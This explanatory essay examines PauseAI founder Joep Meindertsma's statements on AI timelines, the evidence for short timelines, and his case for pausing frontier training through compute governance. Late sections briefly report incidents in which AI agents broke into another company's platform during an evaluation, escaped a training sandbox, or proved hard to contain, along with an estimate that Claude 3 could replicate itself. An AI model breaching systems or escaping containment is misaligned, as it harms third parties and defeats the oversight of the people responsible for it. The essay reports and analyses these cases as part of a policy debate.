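# Joep Meindertsma on AI timelines and the case for pausing now

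## What Meindertsma has said about when dangerous AI could arrive

Joep Meindertsma is a Dutch database engineer and software entrepreneur who founded PauseAI, a campaign group that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. He had earlier co-founded Argu, an open-source platform for online democracy, and was running the software firm Ontola. In May 2023 he put that job on hold and started PauseAI in Utrecht because, according to the group's *About Us*, he could no longer ignore the existential risks from AI. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) also describes the group's first protest, which took place outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. He now chairs the board.

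PauseAI's proposed pause would leave existing AI models in use. It would stop only the training of the largest new ones, until developers can show that they are safe and the public has democratic control over them. Because these systems do not exist yet, the case for pausing now depends a good deal on how soon they could be built. Meindertsma has discussed this in interviews since 2023. PauseAI has also written about it on its website, mostly in unsigned texts that he may have drafted.

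A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The useful ones give a range of dates with probabilities. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, and a training run is the long, expensive computation that produces a new model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has many definitions. In *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2025 interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, Meindertsma described it as AI that can do all of humanity's intellectual work, including research and political lobbying. He used "superintelligence" for a higher level of ability, AI far more capable than all people at practically everything, when he spoke to Greenberg (2024) in *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it safely?*, an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking.

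### "Not in my lifetime", and then GPT-4

Meindertsma came to the subject through the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose talks on superintelligence drew in some of the younger Dutch campaigners. He told Greenberg that for about seven years he saw AI safety as an abstract and very interesting topic that had nothing to do with him. He thought the danger would not arrive in his lifetime or affect his family and friends, and that it was somebody else's problem to fix.

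OpenAI's language models GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) changed that. He began to feel that it could happen in his lifetime, and "could happen pretty soon". Around the launch of GPT-4, he cried every few days for perhaps two months, and he compares the experience to being diagnosed with a dangerous disease.

Meindertsma gave this account after he had founded a campaign because of the change it describes, which was a change in feeling at least as much as in estimate. The change in estimate was still large, since he was 31 in May 2023 and "not in my lifetime" had meant roughly half a century or more. His new view was that it "could" happen sooner, which moves the earliest plausible date much closer but doesn't show which date he thought most likely.

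### The statements of 2023

Meindertsma's first public remarks on timing date from the Brussels protest of 23 May 2023. *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* (Volpicelli, 2023), a Politico article that a blog reposted, quoted him as saying there was a chance that "we are facing extinction in a short frame of time". He did not say how large the chance was or how short the time might be. He said the rate of AI progress scared him most, because he did not see the same rate in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

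In an unsigned press release for that protest, PauseAI (2023) wrote that GPT-4 could not effectively hack or write computer viruses, but that these skills might be "only a few innovations away" and that investment was bringing them closer fast. This estimate is in innovations rather than months, and nobody knows how long an innovation takes.

In the autumn the group turned to the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. PauseAI (2023) told policymakers that writing legislation takes time and "we may not have that long". PauseAI (2024) repeated the point that legislation takes time when it addressed the Seoul summit in May 2024. In the Bletchley press release, Meindertsma, then the group's director, said that forecasters in 2020 had expected human-level AI in 2055 and that the average prediction was now 2026. (The unsigned part of the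 page reports a similar fall, from 2047 to 2026, on the forecasting site Metaculus.) He then asked politicians to "err on the side of caution".

Meindertsma was quoting other people's forecast when he gave the 2026 date. He used how quickly that forecast had changed to argue that governments were underestimating progress. He plainly took the date seriously, but he did not say whether he believed it.

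Three weeks before the summit, PauseAI supporters had been more open about their uncertainty when writing for a different audience. Miller, Elmore and joepio (2023) set out the considerations for and against a pause in *The International PauseAI Protest*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. They ask how far away transformative AI might be but do not give an answer. The name joepio looks like a handle of Meindertsma's, but nothing in the post confirms it.

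The shortest timeline attributed to Meindertsma comes from the Dutch weekly De Groene Amsterdammer. On 30 November 2023, van Heezik (2023) reported in *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* ("Superintelligence on the loose") that Meindertsma thought an AI with the potential to end humanity could exist, possibly within a year. This is the journalist's paraphrase, not a quotation, and omitting any of its three hedges (*potential*, *could* and *possibly*) would make the claim considerably stronger.

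The same article gives a reason not to infer his private estimate from campaign documents. In June 2023 Meindertsma helped launch a Dutch petition calling on politicians to take control of AI. He told van Heezik that his first draft gave existential risk more space but that fewer people would have signed it, so the final text focused on prejudice, disinformation and privacy. The petition therefore understated his concern, and a press release meant to hurry ministers may well overstate it.

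### "Above a 1% chance"

The only number Meindertsma gives as his own comes from the Clearer Thinking episode, which Greenberg published on 25 April 2024, some time after the conversation took place. In it, Meindertsma says the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause came out "about nine months ago", and he speaks of the Bletchley summit as past. That puts the recording around the turn of the year, probably within weeks of the Groene article.

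When Greenberg asked about people who think dangerous AI is still far off, Meindertsma agreed that it would be wrong to pause too early. But he said researchers' estimates had been dropping fast since GPT-3 and GPT-4, and asked how much risk people were willing to accept before they stopped. He thought the chance that the next training run would create dangerous AI was already above 1%, and he considered that enough reason to pause now.

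"Above 1%" is a minimum, which someone could honestly give whether they believed the true figure was 2% or 60%. It also refers to one training run, not a year, so converting it to a date requires further assumptions. If every run carried a constant and independent 1% chance of producing a dangerous model, it would take 69 runs for the probability of at least one to exceed 50%. At 5% per run, it would take 14. Meindertsma would reject the constant, since he thinks the chance is growing with each new model, but the arithmetic shows that the figure alone gives little indication of when he expects a dangerous model.

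Another remark in the episode bears on the low end of the range. Meindertsma said that training a new and very large model is "probably safe" but has a nonzero and growing chance of being the worst thing that ever happened to mankind. He also told the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in case they were listening, that he did not think it was too late to slow down. He did not predict that the next model would be catastrophic. His view fits the Groene paraphrase well enough, because if a new frontier model is due within the year and has a small chance of being dangerous, then dangerous AI is possible within the year.

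### Dangerous before superintelligent

Meindertsma's "dangerous level" can include AI that falls short of superintelligence. Greenberg raised the objection that intelligence is not one quantity, since GPT-4 already knew more than any human but was less capable than most people in other ways. Meindertsma agreed and suggested picturing a circular chart with a spike for each ability, on which GPT-4 and humans have different shapes. He said some combination of spikes would make an AI very dangerous, whether or not it beat people at everything, but he did not know what that combination would look like or how anyone could predict it.

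Meindertsma's favourite example comes from software, his own field. A zero-day is a flaw that a program's developers have not discovered, so no fix exists. Finding one is slow and expensive; he put the price at about $100,000. GPT-4 could already find some vulnerabilities in code. If a later model could find zero-days for a few cents each, well-meaning users would start fixing their systems, but a fix takes a couple of weeks on average to reach the machines that need it. During those weeks, a small number of attackers could break into a very large number of computers, which society depends on for nearly everything.

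He had made the same point to van Heezik, who quoted him directly. He was most worried that criminals or vandals would use AI to hack all sorts of systems, which he said could happen relatively soon. This would require only an AI that is better than a good hacker at finding security holes, not a superintelligence able to take over the world. He prefers the term "catastrophic risks", which covers more than extinction.

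So his dates for danger can be earlier than his dates for AGI, whatever those are, and arguing that AGI is decades away does not answer him. But in his reply to Greenberg, he went from researchers' estimates for "superhuman capabilities" to his own 1% for "dangerous level" AI without noting that these are different events. He also named no test that outsiders could use to tell whether a model had reached the dangerous level. It is much easier to believe that a mass hacking tool could arrive soon than that humanity could end soon, and "above 1%" could refer to either.

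### July 2025

A year and a half later, Meindertsma described to Corporate Crime Reporter a superintelligence that could run the world from a data centre, but said current models were "just not smart enough to do this". He thought AI was rapidly approaching the point where it would be smart enough to help with AI research. He said PauseAI's main goal was to keep AI from reaching that point, because models much smarter than people would follow. He also expected superintelligence "pretty soon" after AGI.

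These claims describe a sequence in which AI first helps with AI research and soon afterward surpasses human ability, but they don't give a year for any step. The first step is also vaguely defined, since "meaningfully contribute" could describe a good programming assistant or an AI that outdoes a leading scientist. PauseAI calls the latter level the Ilya threshold, after the researcher Ilya Sutskever.

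The interviewer gave Meindertsma an opening to name a date by citing the journalist Karen Hao as saying that AGI is unlikely to arrive anytime soon. Meindertsma instead responded to the claim that machines will never outsmart humans, which he called naive. He argued that computers can simulate neurons, that chips are faster than brains, and that no birth canal limits their size. He said one of the companies will get there at some point. Someone could accept all of this and still expect AGI in 2080, because his arguments address whether it will arrive rather than when.

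### What kind of claim he is making

The 1% is a lower limit on a risk. Much of the rest, including "We may not have that long" and "err on the side of caution", is advice about how to act under uncertainty, which is easy to mistake for prediction. Someone can recommend acting as if AGI were months away while thinking it probably is not. None of these statements is a forecast with a date and a probability that could later be checked. No median date from Meindertsma, meaning the year by which he thinks AGI is more likely than not, has come to light in Dutch or English, and neither has any statement on timing from 2026.

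Some of what Meindertsma said changed after 2023. His early remarks gave short periods, "a short frame of time" and possibly a year. The year in the Groene article ended in November 2024, and eight months later he was saying that models could not yet do what he feared. This does not refute him, because he had said only that it was possible within a year. By 2025 he was talking about a milestone instead of a period. The danger he emphasized had also changed, from hacking to AI that improves AI. He told Corporate Crime Reporter that the group had been saying this "basically" since day one, but neither the Brussels nor the Bletchley press release mentions AI doing AI research. The demand did not change, and in mid-2025 PauseAI described its goal as the same one it had when he founded it.

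PauseAI's statements from the end of 2025 onward are not evidence of Meindertsma's timeline, because Maxime Fournes has spoken for the organisation since then. PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, a newsletter from early December 2025, announced that Fournes, a former machine learning engineer who had led the French chapter, would become chief executive. Early in 2026 he asked members of the European Parliament to support a pause, as reported in PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. His tone differs from Meindertsma's. On his appointment, he described a race against people whose "God-like entity", once built, would in all probability kill everybody. Meindertsma, who thought the next training run would probably be safe, may agree about the eventual outcome, but he has not put it that way in these interviews.

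## The evidence offered that it could come soon

Meindertsma told Greenberg that researchers' estimates were falling, but he said little about why anyone should trust them. PauseAI argues the case at greater length in an essay on its website, *Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think*, which covers the growth of chips, data and algorithms, a forecasting question whose expected date had dropped by decades, and the prospect of AI that improves AI. PauseAI's *Timelines to AGI* is much shorter, with three forecasts and a few lines of comment.

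Neither page has a byline. The essay describes Claude 3, released in March 2024, as Anthropic's latest model and calls Ilya Sutskever the former chief scientist of OpenAI, which he left that May, so it probably took its present form around the middle of 2024. It uses "I think" once, which suggests that one person wrote it rather than a committee. According to PauseAI's instructions for website contributors, the site's code came from a repository under the name joepio, which also appears on the 2023 forum post, but anyone could propose a page by submitting a file. Meindertsma may well have written both pages, but owning the repository doesn't prove that he did, so the only safe attribution is to PauseAI.

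### Compounding growth

According to the essay, AI models need algorithms, data and chips, and all three are improving at once. PauseAI writes that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on 10,000 specialised chips, while Meta had announced 600,000 chips, each ten times as fast, for its next models. GPT-4 learned from about 20 times as much data as GPT-3, and companies were adding video, audio and synthetic data generated by other models. Even small amounts of high-quality synthetic text can improve a model a great deal. PauseAI also points to algorithmic advances such as Mamba, a rival to the Transformer design behind most language models, which has five times the throughput. Tools built around a model can also add ability without a new training run, by letting it work in repeated steps as an agent, look up documents before it answers, or follow a cleverer prompt.

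These gains multiply because each one applies to the result of the others. Sixty times as many chips, each ten times as fast, do 600 times as much computation in the same period. If a better algorithm also halves the computation needed for a given result, the effect is that of 1,200 times as much. This part of the argument is sound, and someone who watches only chip speed will badly underestimate the total gain.

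Some of PauseAI's examples should not be multiplied together, though. A company can't use all its chips for one training run, because it also needs chips to serve its users. Mamba's throughput and the Groq chips, which PauseAI describes as 13 times faster than the competition, mainly make finished models run faster. Data and computation are not independent either, since a bigger training run without new data wastes part of its extra computation.

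A larger problem is that PauseAI concludes that compounding leads to "exponential growth in AI capabilities", when its examples mostly show exponential growth in what goes into the models. If each tenfold increase in inputs raised ability by the same amount, exponential growth in inputs would produce only steady progress.

Predicting a date also requires knowing how much computing power is enough. Suppose effective computing power grows by a factor *g* each year, and some ability needs *R* times as much as today's models used. The ability then arrives in log *R* / log *g* years. If *g* is 10, that is two years when *R* is 100 and twelve years when *R* is a trillion. PauseAI's list is evidence about *g*, but nobody knows *R*. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, similarly argues that even if the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps growing on trend, nobody knows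 what length corresponds to AGI. He also expects *g* to fall, because some of the early growth came from companies spending more and moving existing chip capacity to AI, which they cannot keep doing forever.

Evidence since 2024 on whether the returns are holding up is mixed. In November 2025 Sutskever himself said that adding computing power and data no longer guarantees progress, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected an age of research to follow (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). A year later, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its base models predict text they have not seen. From this record, METR, an evaluation group, calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025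 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, so more chips alone can hardly explain the faster fall. Better methods probably can, which would fit both PauseAI's argument and Sutskever's.

### The weak AGI question

PauseAI's most striking evidence comes from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four tests for a "weakly general" system and asked when one would pass them all. According to PauseAI, the prediction had been 2057 "just three years ago" and was now 2026 or 2027. (Both years stand on the page, apparently an old figure and its replacement.)

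Accounts differ on where the Metaculus forecast started. PauseAI's Bletchley press release gave 2047, while Lifeboat's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) described a fall of about 25 years since early 2020, to January 2026. The forecast clearly fell by two decades or more, but the fall had stopped by the time PauseAI was citing it, and anyone who extrapolated it would have been badly wrong. January 2026 passed with the question still open, and in the middle of that year Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027, some 20 months later than in July 2023. Half of the forecast's probability lay between late September 2026 and November 2029.

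A harder question on the same site, about when the first "general" AI system will arrive, now supports PauseAI's case better than the question PauseAI chose. Its median forecast moved about two and a half years earlier in less than a year, from June 2033 in October 2025 to November 2030 in mid-2026.

PauseAI also simplified the four tests:

| Test | PauseAI's version | What the question requires |
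|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas (working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to) | Above 90% | At least 90% on a robust version, such as the WinoGrande set |
| SAT, the American college entrance exam | Above 75% | 75th percentile on the full mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data |
| Turing test | Pass one | Pass the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award |
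| *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old Atari game | Finish it | Learn it from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play |

A single system has to do all this. It must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in the game.

PauseAI said "with certainty" that GPT-4 had passed two of the four tests, citing its 94.4% on the Winograd schemas and its high SAT scores. That certainty was misplaced, since OpenAI's technical report gives GPT-4 87.5% on WinoGrande, just below the required score. GPT-4's mathematics score was easily high enough, but outsiders could not check how many SAT exams its training data contained. PauseAI thought the other two tests were "in reach". It guessed that GPT-4 failed the Turing test because OpenAI had trained it not to mislead people, and that with some clever setup it could finish the game. PauseAI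 concluded, "We're there, folks. We already have (weak) AGI."

That does not follow even on PauseAI's own scoring, because a system that might pass two tests has not passed them. Under the rules in Metaculus (2023), the question resolves only when someone demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that it can do everything required. PauseAI also used the forecasters' date as evidence and then overruled them on what they were forecasting. It had treated another forecast similarly. In 2022, AI researchers expected it to take 17 years for AI to write a New York Times bestseller, and PauseAI responded that a Chinese professor had won a writing contest with an AI-written book a year later. PauseAI complains that people keep raising the standard for AI, but it lowered the standard in both these cases.

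PauseAI's guess about the Turing test has held up better. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study, published in PNAS in May 2026, in which judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real human 73% of the time. The researchers had given the model a carefully written personality, and models were more convincing when told to act like ordinary people instead of polished assistants, so presentation was indeed part of the obstacle. However, GPT-4.5 is a later model than the one PauseAI was defending, and a Loebner-style test may be harder than the study's.

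Critics of the question object that a system could pass its tests without being generally intelligent. Three of the tests are narrow tasks, and a company could train one network on all of them without making it good at much else. Defenders reply that requiring a unified system rules out a bundle of specialised programs, but one network trained on four tasks might still qualify. None of the tests involves AI research or hacking, so neither a pass nor a failure is much evidence about danger. The delay in passing them is also weak evidence, since the developers of a very capable model may have no interest in a 1984 Atari game.

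PauseAI was early in declaring that machines had beaten humans, and others have since made similar claims. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", a remark that Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, treats as marketing. Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, granted that the model was impressive but denied that success on a benchmark with AGI in its name proved the model was AGI. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra had rejected similar claims about an earlier model in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence and argued for clearer milestones.

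### The forecasts and quotes PauseAI cites

PauseAI's timelines page lists two individual forecasts, both from computer scientists who won the Turing Award. Yoshua Bengio's is 2028 to 2043, with 90% confidence. Geoffrey Hinton, who had earlier thought AGI would take until at least 2070, gives 2028 to 2053. The ranges appear to be "5 to 20 years" and "5 to 30 years" counted from 2023. These forecasts are serious evidence that AGI could arrive within a decade or two, but poor evidence that it could arrive within months, which PauseAI tells readers to prepare for. If Bengio's remaining 10% is split evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave about a 5% chance of AGI before 2028.

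The list is also selective. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s*, an essay that argues for short timelines, cites an expert survey with a median of 2047 and mentions that the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng expected to wait at least decades. PauseAI includes neither, though it could have used the same survey's 10% chance by 2027. PauseAI also warns that past expert predictions about AI were "overly optimistic". If that means experts expected progress too early, as they often did in the field's first decades, the warning counts against the rest of the page.

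The essay's most alarming numbers come from people who have worked inside the AI companies. PauseAI reports that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a 30% chance that, with fine-tuning and clever prompting, Claude 3 could replicate autonomously, meaning copy itself to other computers and keep itself running. This is an estimate of what an existing model could do, not a timeline, so it supports a different worry, that a company can finish a model without knowing its abilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted something similar to the Financial Times in November 2023, saying that predicting what the next model could do was a guessing game until OpenAI had trained it.

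The other source is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who gave a 15% chance of AGI in 2024. The year ended without AGI by any definition that most researchers would accept, but he had given that outcome 85%, so it hardly counts against him. In April 2025 he and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

### The Ilya threshold

PauseAI thinks the most important date is when an AI passes the Ilya threshold and outdoes a scientist like Sutskever. The AI could then design a better version of itself, which would be even better at designing the next. It might do so because its developers told it to, or because greater intelligence would help with whatever other goal it had. PauseAI notes that training GPT-3 took 34 days, so each round might take weeks. Improving the tools around the model, without retraining it, might take minutes.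 The result could be an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress to superintelligence.

Whether the loop explodes depends on how the length of the rounds changes. If the first took 34 days and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of rounds would fit into 68 days. If every round took 34 days, progress would continue at ten or eleven rounds a year. If each improvement were harder to find than the last, the rounds would lengthen and the process could level off. PauseAI gives no reason to expect the halving. Ord still finds an explosion credible but thinks it probably won't happen. AI may speed up coding while progress remains limited by other work, such as choosing the right experiments and coming up with new concepts.

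PauseAI also conflates two levels of ability. Its argument for the feedback loop starts from an AI that can make "meaningful contributions" to algorithms, as many junior researchers can. Such an AI would speed up its developers' work, which is a reason for concern, but it could not replace them. If Sutskever's later view is right and a lack of new ideas now limits progress more than a lack of chips, then the compounding of chips and data matters less, and an AI that could produce such ideas would matter more.

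### Hacking and AI research in late 2026

In 2024 PauseAI wrote that AI could not yet hack better than the best hackers or do AI research as well as the best researchers. It said that gaining either ability would bring "a new regime of increased risk".

The hacking barrier has largely gone. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in hacking ability. In June the research group Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. It was less sure of the practical gain in finding flaws, which Meindertsma's zero-day example depends on. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. A perfect score shows that the test has become too easy, and it does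 not measure the distance to the best human hackers, but the 2024 reassurance no longer holds. PauseAI had written that scaling alone could produce dangerous capabilities "in a year or two", which was about right for hacking.

AI research is following the same trend but is less far along. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Still, the increase was faster than most forecasters would have predicted in 2024. The engineering newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described GPT-6 Astra as the automated AI research intern he had wanted. AI has clearly made "meaningful contributions", but it has not reached the Ilya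 threshold as PauseAI defined it. An intern is less capable than Sutskever, and Anthropic's estimate measures how much work Claude leads, not whether its ideas are better than those of the best scientists.

### Longer forecasts

Some well-informed people still expect a long wait despite this evidence. In July 2026, Ord gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, which he describes as able to take over the world and at least double the pace of science. He argues that the recent leaps came mostly in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check each answer and the model can practise millions of times. Running a café can't be checked this way, and a model learning by trial and error would have to run many cafés at a loss first. He also thinks benchmarks give a misleading picture of the distance left, because when models master one, this tends to reveal another ability nobody thought to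 test.

The researcher Ege Erdil's forecast is a little later still, with a median of 2040 for full automation. He gave that figure in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026.

These are medians, and both men put substantial probability on much earlier dates. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. Ord's 80% range was roughly three years to more than a hundred, which implies about a 10% chance of transformative AI by the middle of 2029 if the remaining 20% is split evenly between earlier and later dates. He thought it unlikely within nine months but would not rule it out.

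## Why he wants the pause before the next training run

Meindertsma wants governments to stop the next large training run even though he thinks that run would probably be safe. He explained why to Greenberg in answers to several separate questions, which fit together into one argument:

1. Nobody can tell in advance which abilities a newly trained model will have.
2. People can end a pause when they choose, but they cannot undo the creation of superhuman AI.
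3. They should therefore stop once the chance of creating a dangerous model exceeds the small level they are willing to tolerate, instead of waiting for the median forecast.
4. For the next run that chance is already above 1%, which is too high.

Meindertsma thinks the timing of a pause matters. "You don't want to pause too early, right?" he said, explaining that AI can be very valuable and a pause would prevent some innovation. He considered some possible triggers for a pause (the median of researchers' estimates, the earliest tenth of them, a 1% chance) and settled on the 1% chance.

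Greenberg suggested that a company might instead reach safety gradually, by building a model, fixing its faults and then building the next. Meindertsma replied that the steps between models were already "incredibly large". Each training run costs so much that a company has a reason to make a big jump, and competition pushes it to release the result quickly.

### What a 1% chance amounts to

Suppose, for illustration, that every training run has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous model and that the runs are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* runs does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 4.9% after 5 runs and 9.6% after 10. Real runs are not independent, because companies use similar methods. If one run turns out harmless, the next probably will too, which lowers the combined chance. If the chance per run grows with each new model, as Meindertsma believes, the combined chance is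 higher.

The 1% is Meindertsma's judgement, and he gave no calculation for it. It is hard to check because his first premise is that nobody can predict a model's abilities. If that is true, nobody can show that the chance is 1% rather than 0.01%, but a company cannot show that it is below 1% either. Meindertsma said he would like to ask the heads of the labs how they know for sure that everything will be fine when they train a new model.

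A dangerous model would not necessarily cause extinction. If one dangerous model in ten did (again an invented figure), the risk of extinction would be 0.1% per run and just under 1% over ten runs.

Whether 1% is too much depends on the losses a pause would cause and how much good it would do. Let *p* be the chance of a dangerous model, *H* the harm it would do, *r* the share of the risk that a pause would remove, and *C* the losses from pausing. Pausing is worthwhile if *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*. At 1%, a pause that removed all the risk would be justified if the harm were more than 100 times the losses. That is easy to accept for extinction but much less obvious for a wave of hacking. If the pause removed only a tenth of the risk, the harm would have to be more than 1,000 times the losses. Meindertsma says little about *r*, and most of the objections to an early pause are about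 *r*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on how carefully developers build and test their models, and that with the right choices it can become very small. This is a fair criticism of the constant 1% in the example, but it answers Meindertsma less well, because he doubts that companies racing each other will make those choices.

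### Whether a pause can be undone

Greenberg pointed out that developers might find the proposal frustratingly vague because it gave no clear criteria for ending the pause. Meindertsma agreed, but said that "pressing pause is a reversible option" and that democratic societies can end the pause, while reaching superhuman intelligence would be very hard to reverse.

Resuming training later would not undo every loss from a pause, because some patients would die if it delayed a medical treatment by five years. It is also unclear whether training would resume. PauseAI wants the pause to last until developers can build provably safe AI, which Meindertsma described as AI with a mathematical guarantee against very unsafe behaviour. He conceded Greenberg's objection that any system able to find security holes could find them for an attacker. He was not convinced that anyone could build a provably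 safe system and did not know exactly how to define one. He would leave the standard to mathematicians and safety experts, and he would also want agreement on who owns and controls the AI before training resumed.

The researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, offers a reply that Meindertsma did not make. She thinks a stop is unlikely to last extremely long, because people are unlikely to forget a technology that could benefit them so much. That seems right for a pause with an achievable end condition, but it is less reassuring if the condition is a proof that may not exist.

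His 1% could include a model that is only a tool for mass hacking. The argument from irreversibility is also weaker in that case, because society can recover from many cyberattacks.

### Counting back from the danger

Governments must act before the danger arrives, because a pause takes time to arrange. In the February 2025 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2025) warned that treaties normally take years and called for a faster process that no single country could veto.

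Toby Ord's forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and a roughly 10% chance of arrival by the middle of 2029. If a treaty took four years, a government that accepted a 50% chance of transformative AI arriving first could start negotiating in 2034. One that would accept only a 10% chance should have started in mid-2025, and one that would accept only 1% should have started even earlier. These governments could agree on the forecast and still disagree by nine years or more about when to start.

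A rule this strict would require a pause under almost any timeline. Suppose someone expects one frontier training run a year and gives each a little over a 1% chance of producing a dangerous model. Their median date for the first dangerous model is nearly 70 years away, which is roughly the "not in my lifetime" view Meindertsma held before GPT-3, yet under his rule they should support a pause today. His concession about pausing too early therefore rules out very little, and the falling forecasts he cites matter less to his conclusion than he suggests.

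Holly Elmore of PauseAI US accepts this consequence because she thinks the case for a pause does not depend on timelines. This is her reply, not Meindertsma's. On her view, a failed forecast would not weaken the case, but anyone who holds it must be willing to defend a pause that might begin decades before the danger.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough for him

Most regulation proposed in 2023 relied on pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a finished model's abilities and safety before its release. Meindertsma welcomed such tests but told Greenberg that they still allow a company to create a dangerous model. Once it exists, someone could steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or leak them, as happened with Meta's Llama. An accident could also happen inside the lab before release. The tests could miss an ability, and developers could add new abilities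 afterwards, as they did by connecting GPT-4 to other software and giving it a long-term memory.

Better security and more realistic tests would reduce some of these risks. Abilities that tests miss are harder to deal with, because testers cannot look for a danger nobody has thought of.

The American approach in 2026 still centred on release. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). By then a model has already existed for some time. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests.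 METR's investigation of a July incident found that OpenAI agents had broken into another company's platform during a cybersecurity evaluation. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

These cases support Meindertsma's claim that a model can do harm before its release. In July, the harm occurred during a test. But testing is also how companies learn that a model is hard to control, so these cases don't show that it is useless.

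*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on AI governance, proposes instead that developers pause when evaluations find dangerous capabilities. They could do so voluntarily, by agreement with each other, through a shared auditor or because the law required it. This would largely avoid pausing too early, but the pause would begin only once at least one dangerous model existed, which is the situation Meindertsma wants to prevent.

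### Stopping a run through its chips

Greenberg raised the common objection that responsible developers would pause while the worst ones carried on. Meindertsma agreed that this would happen if governments handled the pause badly. He said the threat of a fine would not be enough, so governments would have to make training difficult. He thought this was possible because Nvidia supplied nearly all the chips for training AI, TSMC in Taiwan made them, and TSMC depended on machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI's *Building the pause button* adds that the largest runs are hard to hide because of their scale, "at least in the near future".

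This approach, known as compute governance, is the subject of *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). Meindertsma is the seventh of its eight authors, so the paper is better evidence of what he endorses than of what he contributed. The authors use the amount of computation as a stand-in for risk because regulators can measure it and act on it before a dangerous model exists. They mention limits of 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster of chips. A cluster running at the second limit would reach the first in about 28 hours.

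Any fixed limit on computation becomes outdated as better algorithms achieve the same result with less. Under the proposal, experts would therefore revise the limit when a new model matches older ones using less computation. Evaluations would help them set the limit but would not trigger the pause.

The paper describes several ways to build limits into the hardware:

| Mechanism | How it works | Time needed, estimated in 2025 | Main weakness |
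|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | A chip slows down or stops after a set amount of computation until its owner obtains a new licence | Within a year, using firmware | Tampering and forged licences |
| Fixed sets | Only a limited group of chips can exchange data quickly | Less than a year | Developers can spread training across groups |
| Tamper-proof caps | A supervising processor, sealed in with the chip, counts operations and halts it at the limit | Several years | Developers can split a large run into small ones |
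| Model locking | Chips encrypt the model so that it runs only on authorised hardware | One to five years | The original developer can still misuse it |

Governments would also track chips from factory to data centre, check the identity of cloud customers, and control exports and production.

Timing is a problem for the authors' case. They cite the estimate in *AI 2027* that labs could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028, but hardware that needs several years of research from 2025 might arrive too late. The quicker options are weaker. Firmware is easier to tamper with, and the authors acknowledge that Google DeepMind researchers have trained models across groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual data traffic between them. So an early pause would depend mostly on inspections, chip tracking and export controls, and on governments being willing to enforce them,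 which the authors do not assume.

PauseAI changed the wording of its proposal more than the limits. In October 2024, it asked for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" (PauseAI, 2024). Four months later, it asked for a "temporary" pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". Both versions cover models with more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) or more than 10²⁵ training operations. The older version also covered any model that developers expected to outperform GPT-4. The newer version replaced this criterion with a score above 86% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which GPT-4 scored almost exactly 86%.

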